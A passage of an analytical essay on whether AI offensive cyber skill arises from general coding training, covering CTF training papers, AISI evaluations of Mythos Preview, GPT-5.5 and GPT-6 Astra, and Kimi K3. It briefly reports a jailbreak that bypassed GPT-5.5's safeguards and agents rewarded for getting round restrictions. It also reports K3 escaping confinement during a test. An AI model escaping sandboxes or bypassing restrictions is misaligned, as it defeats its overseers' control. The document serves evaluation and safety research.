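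In the CTF-Dojo paper, Zhuo and colleagues assert that code-centred training fails to transfer, but they cite *Cyber-Zero* for this and don't test it themselves. One comparison in their results weakly supports the claim: the coding specialist Qwen3-Coder solved 24.5% of the challenges, while the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 30.3%. But those models differ in far more than their coding practice. The two papers therefore provide only one test of transfer, and its baseline is uncertain. SWE-agent-LM also learned from example transcripts, so the test doesn't bear directly on reinforcement learning.

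### Reinforcement learning on cryptography puzzles

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) did use reinforcement learning in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, though on security tasks and with a weak model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on easy, automatically generated cryptography puzzles that the agent could solve by running Python code. Their main measure is the share of puzzles the model solves at least once in eight attempts.

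On new puzzles of the same kind, this share reached about 90% in each of three training runs. The size of the gain is uncertain because the results table implies a starting score of 10%, while the introduction gives 35%. The 10% is the untrained model's score on the full test set of 50 puzzles, but the final scores apparently cover only the easy ones, so 35% would be the fairer baseline. The gain is large even from 35%. But the trained models were inconsistent, and solved only 14% to 24% of the puzzles in at least five of the eight attempts.

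Some of the improvement had little to do with cryptography. Before training, the model often wrote valid code and then invented an answer instead of running it. During training, the share of its code that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly within the first 30 of about 250 steps. The share of attempts that reached the right answer rose more gradually, from 10% to 30%.

Muzsai and colleagues tested whether the gain extended to other kinds of challenge, using 120 tasks from picoCTF, which also covers websites, forensics, reverse engineering and program exploitation. Two of the three trained models scored 18%, and the third scored 8%. The starting score is 7% in the paper's table but 10% in its text.

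Muzsai and colleagues describe this as generalisation, but they don't break the score down by category. Their agent also couldn't efficiently process the files that came with 95 of the 120 tasks, leaving 25 without that obstacle. A score of 18% is about 22 tasks, so the better models may have solved nearly everything within their reach, and those tasks may have been mostly cryptography. The result is compatible with either broad transfer or no transfer beyond cryptography.

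A multiple-choice test on cryptography was even less informative. One trained model rose from 4% to 19%, and the other two did not improve. The questions had four to eight options. Where only one is correct, random guessing would find it at least once in eight attempts on roughly two-thirds of the questions or more. A score of 4% is so far below chance that the models were probably struggling with the unfamiliar format. As with SWE-agent-LM, a poor result in a new setting does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

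### Skills that stay where the agent learned them

A model can improve at the skill it practises without improving at other tasks. In the *unix-ctf* experiment, every practice task required the agent to recover a string hidden with a feature of the Unix system. The test used hiding techniques kept out of training. The untrained model solved 11.6% of the test tasks, the version trained only with reinforcement learning solved 27.6%, and the version that also had an earlier imitation stage solved 43.6%. Yet the version with the imitation stage was the one that gained nothing on outside hacking challenges. Each version came from one training run, so the reversal could be partly luck.

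Agents built only for attack can be even narrower. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained attack policies in one network simulator and ran them in others without retraining. Unlike language models, these policies choose from a fixed list of moves and have no knowledge from outside the simulator. One policy won 99.1% of its episodes in the simulator it was trained in and 47.4% in a similar one, even though the researchers had translated the new simulator's observations and moves into the format it was trained on. In a less similar simulator, with the same kind of translation, the policy won none of its 20 episodes. It did almost nothing and took over no machines, while an agent choosing moves at random took over an average of 2.6 of the 8 it needed.

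SWE-agent-LM's score of zero shows that narrow fine-tuning can leave a small model almost helpless, even though its pretraining should usually prevent such a complete failure.

### Why frontier models may behave differently

The largest model in the two Amazon papers has 32 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the model Surge AI trained. The limited evidence suggests that narrow training harms larger models less. The seven-billion-parameter SWE-agent-LM scored zero, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored a little over half as much as the comparison model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but Surge AI's much larger model improved on unfamiliar coding tasks after its practice.

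The small models also started from very low scores. Before training, none of the Amazon researchers' models had solved as much as 5% of NYU CTF Bench. An agent that weak probably lacks several necessary abilities, so improving one of them, such as checking its own work, will seldom turn a failure into a success. The same improvement could greatly help a stronger agent that fails at only one step.

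The tasks were short as well. Most of CTF-Dojo's successful transcripts took between 5 and 15 turns, and Muzsai and colleagues' agent could run code at most four times per attempt. By contrast, Surge AI's trained model took a median of 98 steps on one of its coding benchmarks. The working habits that seem most likely to carry over from coding practice make little difference in a puzzle that takes ten commands, and a limit of 40 turns leaves little room for them to help.

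Finally, the comparison scores are old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the CTF-Dojo paper, solved 39.0% of the 323 challenges. Claude Mythos Preview has since succeeded in most of its attempts at expert-level hacking challenges, though Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for hacking.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, trained a newer open-weight model, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, on security transcripts, again by imitation. Its score on CyberGym, a benchmark that gives agents one hour per task to reproduce real flaws in existing software, rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. Specialised training therefore still helps a model twelve times the size of the largest one in the 2025 papers. But two larger general-purpose open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, also beat Qwen's original score without this training, reaching 43.3% and 51.7% in the same harness.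 Yang and colleagues treat them as having no specialised security training, but their developers may have included security tasks in the general mix.

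## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5: is offensive skill a by-product of general training?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack. It attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, training on hidden security tasks may have contributed little to the skill of general-purpose models like those that outscored the untrained Qwen on CyberGym.

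It is plausible that offensive skill is a by-product of general training. Mythos Preview's general scores jumped along with its hacking scores, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about the same level in the same month. But Anthropic describes the training data only as a proprietary mix, so outsiders can't tell how much security work the general training included. Later tests show that offensive skill is growing very fast, but not where it comes from.

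### Anthropic's statement and the scores behind it

According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its cyber abilities, which emerged from general improvements. Anthropic made the point more strongly on its page for Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to the model for defensive work. Anthropic called the model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability", reasoning that a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its flaws.

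This argument works better for finding flaws than for exploiting them. A programmer who repairs a crash has to understand what caused it. An attacker also has to make the faulty program do what they want, and ordinary software work gives little practice at that.

The main scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The model solved each of the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran in all ten attempts. The best models that Zhuo and colleagues trained had solved 7 of the full set of 40 the previous August. Anthropic now considers the benchmark too easy to be informative. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks with one attempt each.

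A test on the Firefox browser came closer to exploit development. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in one version of Firefox, and asked it to turn them into a working exploit. The test left out some of the browser's protective layers, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, whereas Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work on the same flaws. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, so the 250 trials provide less evidence than 250 independent trials would. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

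| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (general command-line work) | 65.4% | 82.0% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 67% | 83% |
| The Last Ones (average steps completed, of 32) | 16 | 22 |
| Firefox flaws the model could exploit | 1 | 4 |

The gains on Terminal-Bench and CyberGym are almost equal, as one might expect if a general improvement caused both. But the tests have no common scale, so the match may be a coincidence.

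The leap in exploitation is much larger, but it need not have required special training. Suppose an exploit takes ten consecutive steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the exploit in 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of its attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real exploits are messier, because some steps are much harder than others and an agent can go back and retry. Still, a general gain in reliability could take a model from almost never completing an exploit to doing so dependably. Targeted practice on exploits could do the same.

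AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But in another outside test that Anthropic describes, it failed to find any new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

### GPT-5.5 and AISI's "if"

AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 showed that the jump was not peculiar to Anthropic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates on AISI's expert-level tasks:

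| Model | Expert-level tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The gap between the top two models is within the margin of error. AISI's earlier report had put Mythos Preview at 73%, so a difference of a few points means little. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is more substantial. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts according to the first reports and 3 of 10 according to AISI's later account. Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 had yet completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment.

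According to Digital Watch, AISI wrote that if offensive skill is emerging as a by-product of wider gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* leaves out the "if" and presents the by-product explanation as AISI's view of the trend. The condition matters because AISI had tested what the finished models could do and had not run an experiment on their training.

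Further increases followed quickly, but the same would have happened if developers had been buying more security tasks every month, so the speed does not confirm the condition.

Two companies reaching the same level at about the same time is slightly better evidence. If Mythos Preview's skill had come from some unusual set of hacking tasks at Anthropic, OpenAI probably would not have matched it within weeks. But developers buy training tasks from outside firms, and may buy similar ones. They also compete for the same customers, including security companies. Both could therefore have added security work to their general training at around the same time without copying each other.

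The answer affects which safeguards make sense. If the skill comes with general ability, a developer that wants to sell a strong coding model has to rely on controlling who uses it and how. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to vetted partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypassed those safeguards for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

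### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Anthropic's wording rules out a deliberate programme to give Mythos Preview these abilities, but the general training mix could still have included security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic used no security-related tasks at all. If true, that would be much better evidence for the by-product explanation, but it does not follow from what Anthropic said.

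The system card's description of training fits either version. Anthropic used public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The public web text almost certainly contains software advisories, security research and solutions to old hacking challenges. The private datasets could include tasks from outside suppliers, and the synthetic data could include an earlier model's successful attempts at security work. Anthropic says it filtered the data, but not whether it removed any of this material.

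Security tasks are also hard to define. Anthropic's own monitoring system treats computer worms, exploit development and vulnerability finding as separate categories. Anthropic expects almost no legitimate use in the first, some in the second and frequent legitimate use in the third. A normal coding dataset could easily contain thousands of tasks that involve finding vulnerabilities. For example, an agent might have to find out why a program mishandles a malformed file and fix the program. A developer could file this under debugging and truthfully say that it had no hacking programme, even though the agent had practised a good part of what an attacker does.

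Anthropic partly explains the general jump. It attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by human researchers, and says it withholds the details because they are sensitive. Advances that improved the model across many fields would fit the by-product explanation well. But outsiders can't check whether these advances did so, or whether Anthropic also changed the mix of tasks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and that some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. These objections concern how exceptional the model was and give no reason to doubt Anthropic's account of its training. Anthropic's staff are in the best position to know how the model was trained, but their account is vague.

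Anthropic could remove most of the vagueness without publishing the data. The most useful figure would be the number of security tasks in reinforcement learning, along with how Anthropic defined a security task and what share of training those tasks took up. The same count for mid-training and synthetic data would show whether hacking transcripts entered training outside reinforcement learning. To find out how much the agent learned from bypassing restrictions, Anthropic would have to sample rewarded attempts at ordinary tasks and report how many included a bypass.

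A few hundred well-chosen examples can have a large effect, as CTF-Dojo's did on small models, so counting the tasks of each kind would not be enough to show how much each kind contributed. Scores from different points in training would help. If exploit skill rose sharply while the model trained only on ordinary coding tasks, security practice during that period could not be the cause.

AISI has already published part of such a series. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The change on The Last Ones could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.37), but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. If Anthropic disclosed what training it had added between the two versions, comparing them would be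 more informative than any comparison between models from different companies.

The best evidence would come from comparing models trained with and without the relevant tasks. Repeating a frontier training run would be extremely expensive, but a smaller model could provide a useful estimate. Anthropic could also let external reviewers inspect a sample of the training tasks confidentially, on the same terms under which it gave reviewers additional detail about the research advances behind Mythos Preview.

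### How AISI measures the trend

Benchmarks such as Cybench stop being useful for tracking progress once models solve every task in them. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, which measures a model's skill by the time a human expert would need for the tasks the model can complete.

AISI gives each task in its suite of narrow cyber tasks an expert completion time. It then uses a model's success rates across the suite to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be before the model's chance of success falls below a chosen level, usually 80%. In AISI's worked example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes. This means that, in AISI's set-up, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the suite. It would succeed less often on longer tasks, but would still solve some.

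To describe the trend, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models available at each date. If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for the period since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

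Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump, partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the sixth as well when AISI removed its token limit. If a model never fails at the longest tasks, AISI cannot measure the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%.

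The limit of 2.5 million tokens per task lowers scores, so the published horizons understate what an attacker with more tokens could do. AISI keeps the limit to compare new models with old ones, and says that without it the success rates would be too high to calculate horizons. On its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes performance there as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same amount of progress.

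Other uncertainties affect the exact rate more than the direction. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, and the experts it timed may have been unusually fast or slow. The curve is also based on few models, but when AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI compared its estimate with one from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons for software engineering. AISI calculated that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period, excluding Mythos Preview. The two rates are too close to tell which skill was growing faster. This comparison is probably the best quantitative evidence that offensive and general technical skill have risen together.

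### From undefended networks to Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. Its answer was Zero Energy, which the security firm SpecterOps helped it build. AISI tested three OpenAI models on this network, with results that Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, summarises:

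| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved it in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved it in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the article's title is the length of a single GPT-6.2 Astra run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had taken five months to build the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range to hold out for much longer.

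AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes its purpose as testing whether models can find and exploit a route through a network that reviewers have checked for security weaknesses. The result is therefore more impressive than success on The Last Ones, which has a planted route. A model that had only memorised common attacks would have struggled with this network.

According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. Mehta and colleagues found a similar change after ordinary coding practice, when their trained model wrote a compressor to produce the test files it lacked. This similarity modestly supports the by-product explanation, but an agent trained on long hacking exercises would also have learned to make its own tools, since attackers often have to.

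The test conditions still favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real products and found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That is compatible with the Zero Energy result, because a network can follow many good security practices and still be easier to break into than the best-protected products.

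Even so, one generation of OpenAI models failed to solve a company network with better security than many real ones, and the next generation solved it reliably. AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical". The rating concerns the models' capabilities, regardless of the training that produced them.

### Ordinary coding agents on hacking tasks

Attackers can get a long way without specialised AI tools, as the research organisation RAND found when it retested challenges from its earlier study with human participants. That study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half the participants access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. AI access made no statistically significant difference in most of the comparisons. Almost nobody completed the harder attack chains, even with AI help and eight hours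 to work.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

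The studies differed in two ways. The later one used newer models, and those models acted on the computer themselves instead of advising a person through a chat window. The people in the original study may have misunderstood advice, given up early or failed to ask the right question. RAND didn't also run the 2025 models in Claude Code, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

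A small flaw in the environments in one case let a model build on progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. It also means at least one of the measured times was shorter than it would have been on a fresh system.

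Results on the CyberGym benchmark support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues, who built it, found that general coding harnesses did about as well as harnesses designed for security work. Developers therefore can't rely on leaving out security tools to keep hacking skill out of a product, because a command line and a good coding agent already supply most of what these tasks require.

Neither result shows that coding practice taught the models to hack, because a model keeps what it learned in training whichever harness it runs in. Claude Code would have performed just as well on RAND's challenges if half of the models' terminal practice had been hacking tasks.

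### Why rising together does not identify the cause

Developers have been training models on more tasks, in more fields and for longer, all at the same time, and each increase could raise both coding and hacking scores. The matching growth rates therefore don't show that coding ability drives hacking ability.

A simplified model makes the problem clear. Suppose offensive skill $O$ depends on general ability $G$, the amount of security practice $X$, and the number of rewarded workarounds $W$:

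$$O = aG + bX + cW$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ measure how much each contributes. Now suppose that all three grow in proportion to the overall scale of training, $S$, so that $G = gS$, $X = xS$ and $W = wS$. Then

$$O = (ag + bx + cw)\,S$$

An outsider who follows the scores over time can estimate only the total in brackets. If $a$ is large and the other two terms are zero, general ability explains everything. If $a$ is zero and $b$ is large, security tasks in the training mix explain everything, yet offensive and general skill still rise together. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the total more precise, but would not show how much each term contributes.

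The real relationship is surely less neat, and skills may not add up this way, but it is reasonable to assume that the ingredients grow together. A developer that buys twice as many terminal tasks will probably also get about twice as many security tasks, unless it changes the mix. It will also get more tasks with badly set permissions, and a stronger agent will find more ways to exploit those permissions.

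Cases in which a model is stronger in one skill than the other are more useful, though they still need careful interpretation. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. One explanation is that GLM-5.2 had the specific security skills but was worse at long operations. AISI cautions that the trajectories alone can't show whether a model stalled for lack of cyber skill or for lack of planning and persistence.

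GPT-6 Astra's lack of progress on evasion in Irregular's tests also fits two explanations. If offensive skill is a by-product of general training, the result is easy to explain, because debugging and server administration give an agent no reason to hide. But a training mix with many exploit tasks and few evasion tasks would have produced the same pattern.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 appears to be a strong coding model that is bad at exploit development. This is harder to explain under the simplest by-product account, in which coding ability alone is enough to produce offensive skill.

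## Kimi K3: a strong coding model with weak exploit results

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, programs about as well as the best American models but is worse at exploiting software, which suggests that offensive skill does not come automatically with coding ability. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. It produced no complete exploits, while the leading US models averaged 20. K3 came closer to those models in a simulated network attack, so general ability seems to carry over more readily to long network operations than to exploit development. But K3 may also be a weaker general model than its coding scores imply, which would make its poor exploit results less surprising.

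### How good K3 is at coding

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, compares the model with American rivals and with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. These are four of its coding results:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 | 46.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
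| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 64.9 | 67.3 |
| SWE-Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |

Moonshot ran K3 at maximum reasoning effort, mostly in the company's own harness. That harness doesn't seem to have helped much on DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.3 in a different one. Outside testing also puts K3 near the top. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 on its general index, compared with 59.9 for Fable 5, 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.1 for GLM-5.2.

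In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought public benchmarks overstated the model's ability. He cited a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The score placed K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about six months behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Results for GLM-5.2 give some reason to take his concern seriously. Z.ai had placed that model's ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test. CAISI wrote the test itself so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

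### The joint assessment

UK AISI and CAISI published their results a week after K3's release. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores and the result for GLM-5.2 on full code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
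| Full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without completing an exploit because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. According to TechInformed, it grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to full code execution. All of K3's credit came from the earlier stages. With no success in 41 tasks, its true success rate on flaws like these is probably below 9%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

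On The Last Ones, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models had completed it in six and seven. We can't infer much about K3's reliability from one success in ten. GPT-5.5 had completed the same range in two or three of ten attempts, and the difference between it and K3 could easily be due to chance.

Refusals probably don't explain K3's low scores, since it attempted both exploits and network attacks with its safeguards on. The institutes had disabled the US models' safeguards for the tests. The public versions of those models keep their safeguards on, so they would have given the public less help than the tested versions could.

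Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes could also run only some of their usual tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench, whereas the estimates for other models are based on several kinds of task. If exploit development is K3's weakest area, that estimate is too low.

A technical fault could conceivably have lowered the scores. Moonshot warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if a harness fails to pass its earlier reasoning back to it. The assessment reports no such problem, and the fault should have hurt K3's performance at least as much in the network attack, which required K3 to work through a very long session.

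### Network attacks and exploit development

GLM-5.2 gives a useful baseline for comparing the two skills. K3 was the better general model of the two, so one can ask how much of the distance between GLM-5.2 and the US frontier it covered on each test:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{K3} - \text{GLM-5.2}}{\text{US frontier} - \text{GLM-5.2}}$$

On Artificial Analysis's general index, with Fable 5 as the frontier, the share is 6.0/8.8, or 68%. It is 6/17.5, or 34%, on The Last Ones, 7.8/51.8, or 15%, on ExploitBench, and zero for full code execution. K3's network skill thus lagged behind its general ability, and its exploit skill lagged much further.

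These percentages are rough because the tests have no common scale and the US models in the cyber average may not be the ones with the best general scores. The 34% is also probably generous, because TechInformed notes that the later steps of The Last Ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge. Those steps include reverse engineering and further exploitation, so K3 may have stalled partly because it lacked the skills that ExploitBench tests.

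General unreliability alone would not easily explain this pattern. It could make K3 fail at almost every exploit, but K3 completed The Last Ones once, and that is also a long chain of steps. K3 seems to have had particular trouble with the steps in exploiting a browser engine, whether because they are harder or because it had practised them less.

Open-weight models do not always do better on networks than on narrower security work. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short cyber tasks but fell behind it on The Last Ones, a network test. Those short tasks do not require working exploits for a modern browser, however, and GLM-5.2 also produced none of those. AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four to seven months, but warned that this did not predict whether they would repeat the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3 did not repeat those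 jumps in exploit development.

K3's results are less surprising if the Epoch index measures its ability better than the coding benchmarks do. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones, one fewer than K3, and almost never exploited the Firefox flaws in Anthropic's test. A model slightly better than Opus 4.6 would probably get about halfway through the network and fail at most browser exploits, as K3 did. Exploit skill might then still be a by-product of general ability, appearing only at a level K3 had not reached. This comparison is only suggestive, because the Firefox test used a different browser and set-up from K3's test.

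### Irregular's more favourable results

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a stronger model. The company ran its own copy of K3 on three benchmark suites. K3 did well on the narrow tasks, solving several challenges, including some in browser exploitation and memory corruption. It was particularly good at adapting publicly known techniques, building the tools it needed and checking each stage before moving on.

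K3 was also the first open-weight model to produce a verified solution on Irregular's suite of long attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had often got through reconnaissance or an early stage of exploitation but never solved a scenario. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the suite at the end of 2025, and closed models first succeeded in early 2026, only some months before K3. On open-ended research into real products, K3 made progress but produced no verified result.

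This supports the idea that K3's general strengths helped it in long operations. But Irregular thinks K3's remaining gap lies less in basic security knowledge than in reliability, meaning its ability to keep a long operation coherent, recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a finished attack. On that view, exploit development would not be a separate weakness.

The two assessments are fairly consistent, since in both K3 made progress on hard vulnerability work but failed to finish it. The tasks also differed in difficulty, because adapting a public technique to a bounded task is easier than building an exploit for a recent Chrome flaw. Irregular gives no success rates for K3, so it is unclear whether the browser tasks K3 solved were typical or exceptional. One verified solution shows that K3 could complete a long scenario, but gives little indication of how often it could do so.

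Informal tests disagreed too. Mowshowitz reports that one developer, Malte Ubl, found K3 similar to GPT-5.5 on a private security benchmark. Another tester, who posts as s1r1us, found it worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of his benchmarks, which covered exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine and general vulnerability discovery. Neither result is detailed enough to settle the matter, but K3 did badly in the tests that included browser exploits.

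### Did K3 learn from a model that refused to hack?

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment before publication. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to a summary of its statement by the research centre CSET.

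The Decoder used this allegation to explain K3's scores. Anthropic runs classifiers that block advanced offensive requests to Fable. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, the training data would have contained plenty of programming and agent work but little exploit development. K3 could then have matched Western models on ordinary benchmarks without acquiring their hacking skill. Mowshowitz had relayed a similar suggestion before the assessment appeared. UK AISI and CAISI did not mention distillation or explain the scores.

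The Decoder says the assessment supports its hypothesis, because disabling the safeguards revealed skills in the US models that a distiller could not easily have accessed. But the institutes would have measured the same gap if K3 had been weak at exploits for any other reason. A refusal also need not have left a distiller without an answer. Moonshot's benchmark notes describe a set-up in which Opus 4.8 answers whatever Fable 5 declines, so a distiller might have received the weaker model's attempt, or another refusal.

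Chinese models were also weak in this area before K3. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on the older DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematical reasoning. Distillation from earlier Claude models could also have caused this weakness, but Fable's classifiers could not have.

The hypothesis also assumes that exploit skill does not follow from coding skill. If it did, a model that learned to program from Claude would have become good at exploits even without any hacking answers to learn from. Someone who sees exploit skill as a by-product of coding skill could reply that K3 imitated Claude's coding habits without acquiring the underlying reasoning. In that case, K3's coding scores would exaggerate its general ability, and its weak exploit scores would need no special explanation.

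Distillation is unlikely to account for K3 as a whole. Mowshowitz thinks it clearly contributed but is far from the whole explanation, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, did not think it could explain away the model's performance.

### Did K3 get too little reinforcement learning?

K3 had plenty of practice environments. Codepointer, citing Moonshot's technical report, says the company created 51.2 million sandboxes for training and evaluation. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine versions of the model, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained a single model to reproduce the strengths of all nine.

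American developers may still have done more, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz cites, thought K3's main shortfall was in pretraining. He estimated that its pretraining was about eight months behind, at a level between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Mowshowitz judged the later training to be closer to the frontier. A weaker base model would have limited what reinforcement learning could add, because K3 may have found few working exploits to reinforce during training.

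What K3 practised may matter more than how much it practised. None of the three domains is security, though the coding and agentic sets could include security tasks. Some of Moonshot's graders also penalised shortcuts, for example by giving no reward on web-development tasks if the agent faked the finished product. Such graders would have rewarded K3 less often for getting round obstacles, but codepointer describes these checks for only some of the tasks.

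K3's training did not make it especially restrained. Moonshot warns that the training's emphasis on long, difficult tasks can lead the model to make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) reports that K3 escaped confinement during a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available online.

### Did K3's training lack security material?

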